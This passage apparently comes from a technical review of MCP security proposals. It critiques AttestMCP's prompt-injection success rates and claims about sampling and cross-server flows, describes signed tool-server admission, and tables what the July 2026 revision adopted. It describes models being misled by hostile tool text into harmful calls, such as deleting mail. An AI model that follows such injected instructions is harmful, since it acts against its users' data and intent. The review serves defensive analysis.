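The overall rates are also inconsistent, because any weighting of the four attack types that gives 52.8% with MCP gives at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, not the reported 12.4%. The discrepancy is small, and the unweighted average for the three attack types measured both with and without MCP is still higher with it (53.7%) than without it (26.4%).

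The experiment doesn't establish that MCP itself caused the success rate to double. The researchers kept the tools, the hostile text and the prompting the same, but the paper doesn't identify what, if anything, the model saw differently. The model doesn't see MCP's messages, only the text that the host takes from them. If that text was identical in both conditions, the protocol had no obvious way to affect the model. If it wasn't, the increase may come from the software the researchers wrote to connect the tools, and might not occur with another host.

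The paper also misstates the rules on sampling, which is a client capability. Its example shows a server declaring `sampling` in the opening handshake, and in its attack a server declares only `resources` but later sends a sampling request. The client can withhold sampling whatever the server declares, so a certificate that limits the server's capabilities would add little here.

The researchers found no label on sampling prompts in Claude Desktop, Cursor or Continue. But Apify's list of clients doesn't mark Cursor as supporting sampling, so Cursor may have had no prompts to label.

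The result for attacks across servers has a different problem. The paper reports 8.7% attack success for AttestMCP, the same figure it gives for forbidding data flows between servers. But by default AttestMCP asks the user before allowing these flows, and in that setting the paper measures 31.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion. If users refused every request, the default would be equivalent to forbidding the flows, but task completion would fall to 61.8%. By the paper's own measurements, neither setting achieves both 8.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion.

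Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that even the 31.7% figure depends on users reviewing each prompt carefully. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so the real figure could be much closer to the 61.3% for unrestricted flows. Maloyan and Namiot also didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP, or measure its parts separately. Restrictions on data flow probably account for most of the improvement, because a certificate can't make a model less likely to follow hostile text in a file.

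All three models date from 2024. The best newer models resisted almost every attack in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current models. The NSA cites the paper when discussing weak session rules, but the citation doesn't independently confirm the measurements.

Some of the paper's argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Servers describe themselves without proof, and the protocol leaves the host to keep servers separate. Tests of CaMeL also showed the trade-off between separation and completed tasks. The evidence for AttestMCP's certificates is much weaker.

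### Admitting a server without trusting all its tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) separates the decision to connect to a server from the decision to use its tools. The server publishes a signed document that states how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host checks the signature against keys it already trusts, then allows only the tools the host's operator has approved for that server. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that sells the system.

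Metere developed the design to use Google's Gmail server safely. Google doesn't publish such a document, so the protection comes from the list of tools, which includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts. If a misled model tries to call a tool that deletes everything, the host refuses before contacting Google, even if the server offers it. Hosts can already enforce a list like this without a signature or any change to MCP.

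Unlike approval of a whole server, the list also excludes tools that the server adds later. But Metere acknowledges that the list doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it was granted.

### What the July 2026 revision adopted

Of these proposals, the maintainers adopted the routing headers. The Model Context Protocol list of changes contains nothing on signed definitions, attestation or separation between servers:

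| Proposal | Status in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Method and name in headers | Required for remote servers |
| Signed tool definitions, as in ETDI | Not adopted |
| Published hashes for each tool (SEP-1766) | Not adopted |
| A standard way to insert programs that check or change messages (SEP-1763) | Not adopted |
| Certificates and authenticated messages, as in AttestMCP | Not adopted |
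| Labels showing which server wrote a sampling prompt | Not adopted, but sampling is deprecated |
| User approval for data moving between servers | Not adopted |

*ADR-004* (2026), a design record from MCP Hangar, a project that manages MCP servers, listed both numbered proposals as still open in May and reported that the project had already built their core functions. The revision addresses part of Maloyan and Namiot's concern about sampling in another way, because the client now knows which of its own calls led to each request.

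The new `extensions` field lets developers add signatures or certificates without changing the core protocol. But a malicious server can leave the extension out, and a host that accepts unsigned servers will then treat it like any other. AttestMCP warns the user if a server that once had a certificate later connects without one, but this doesn't help when the user first installs a malicious server. A host gets the full benefit only if it refuses unsigned servers, which few hosts can practically do while most servers remain unsigned.
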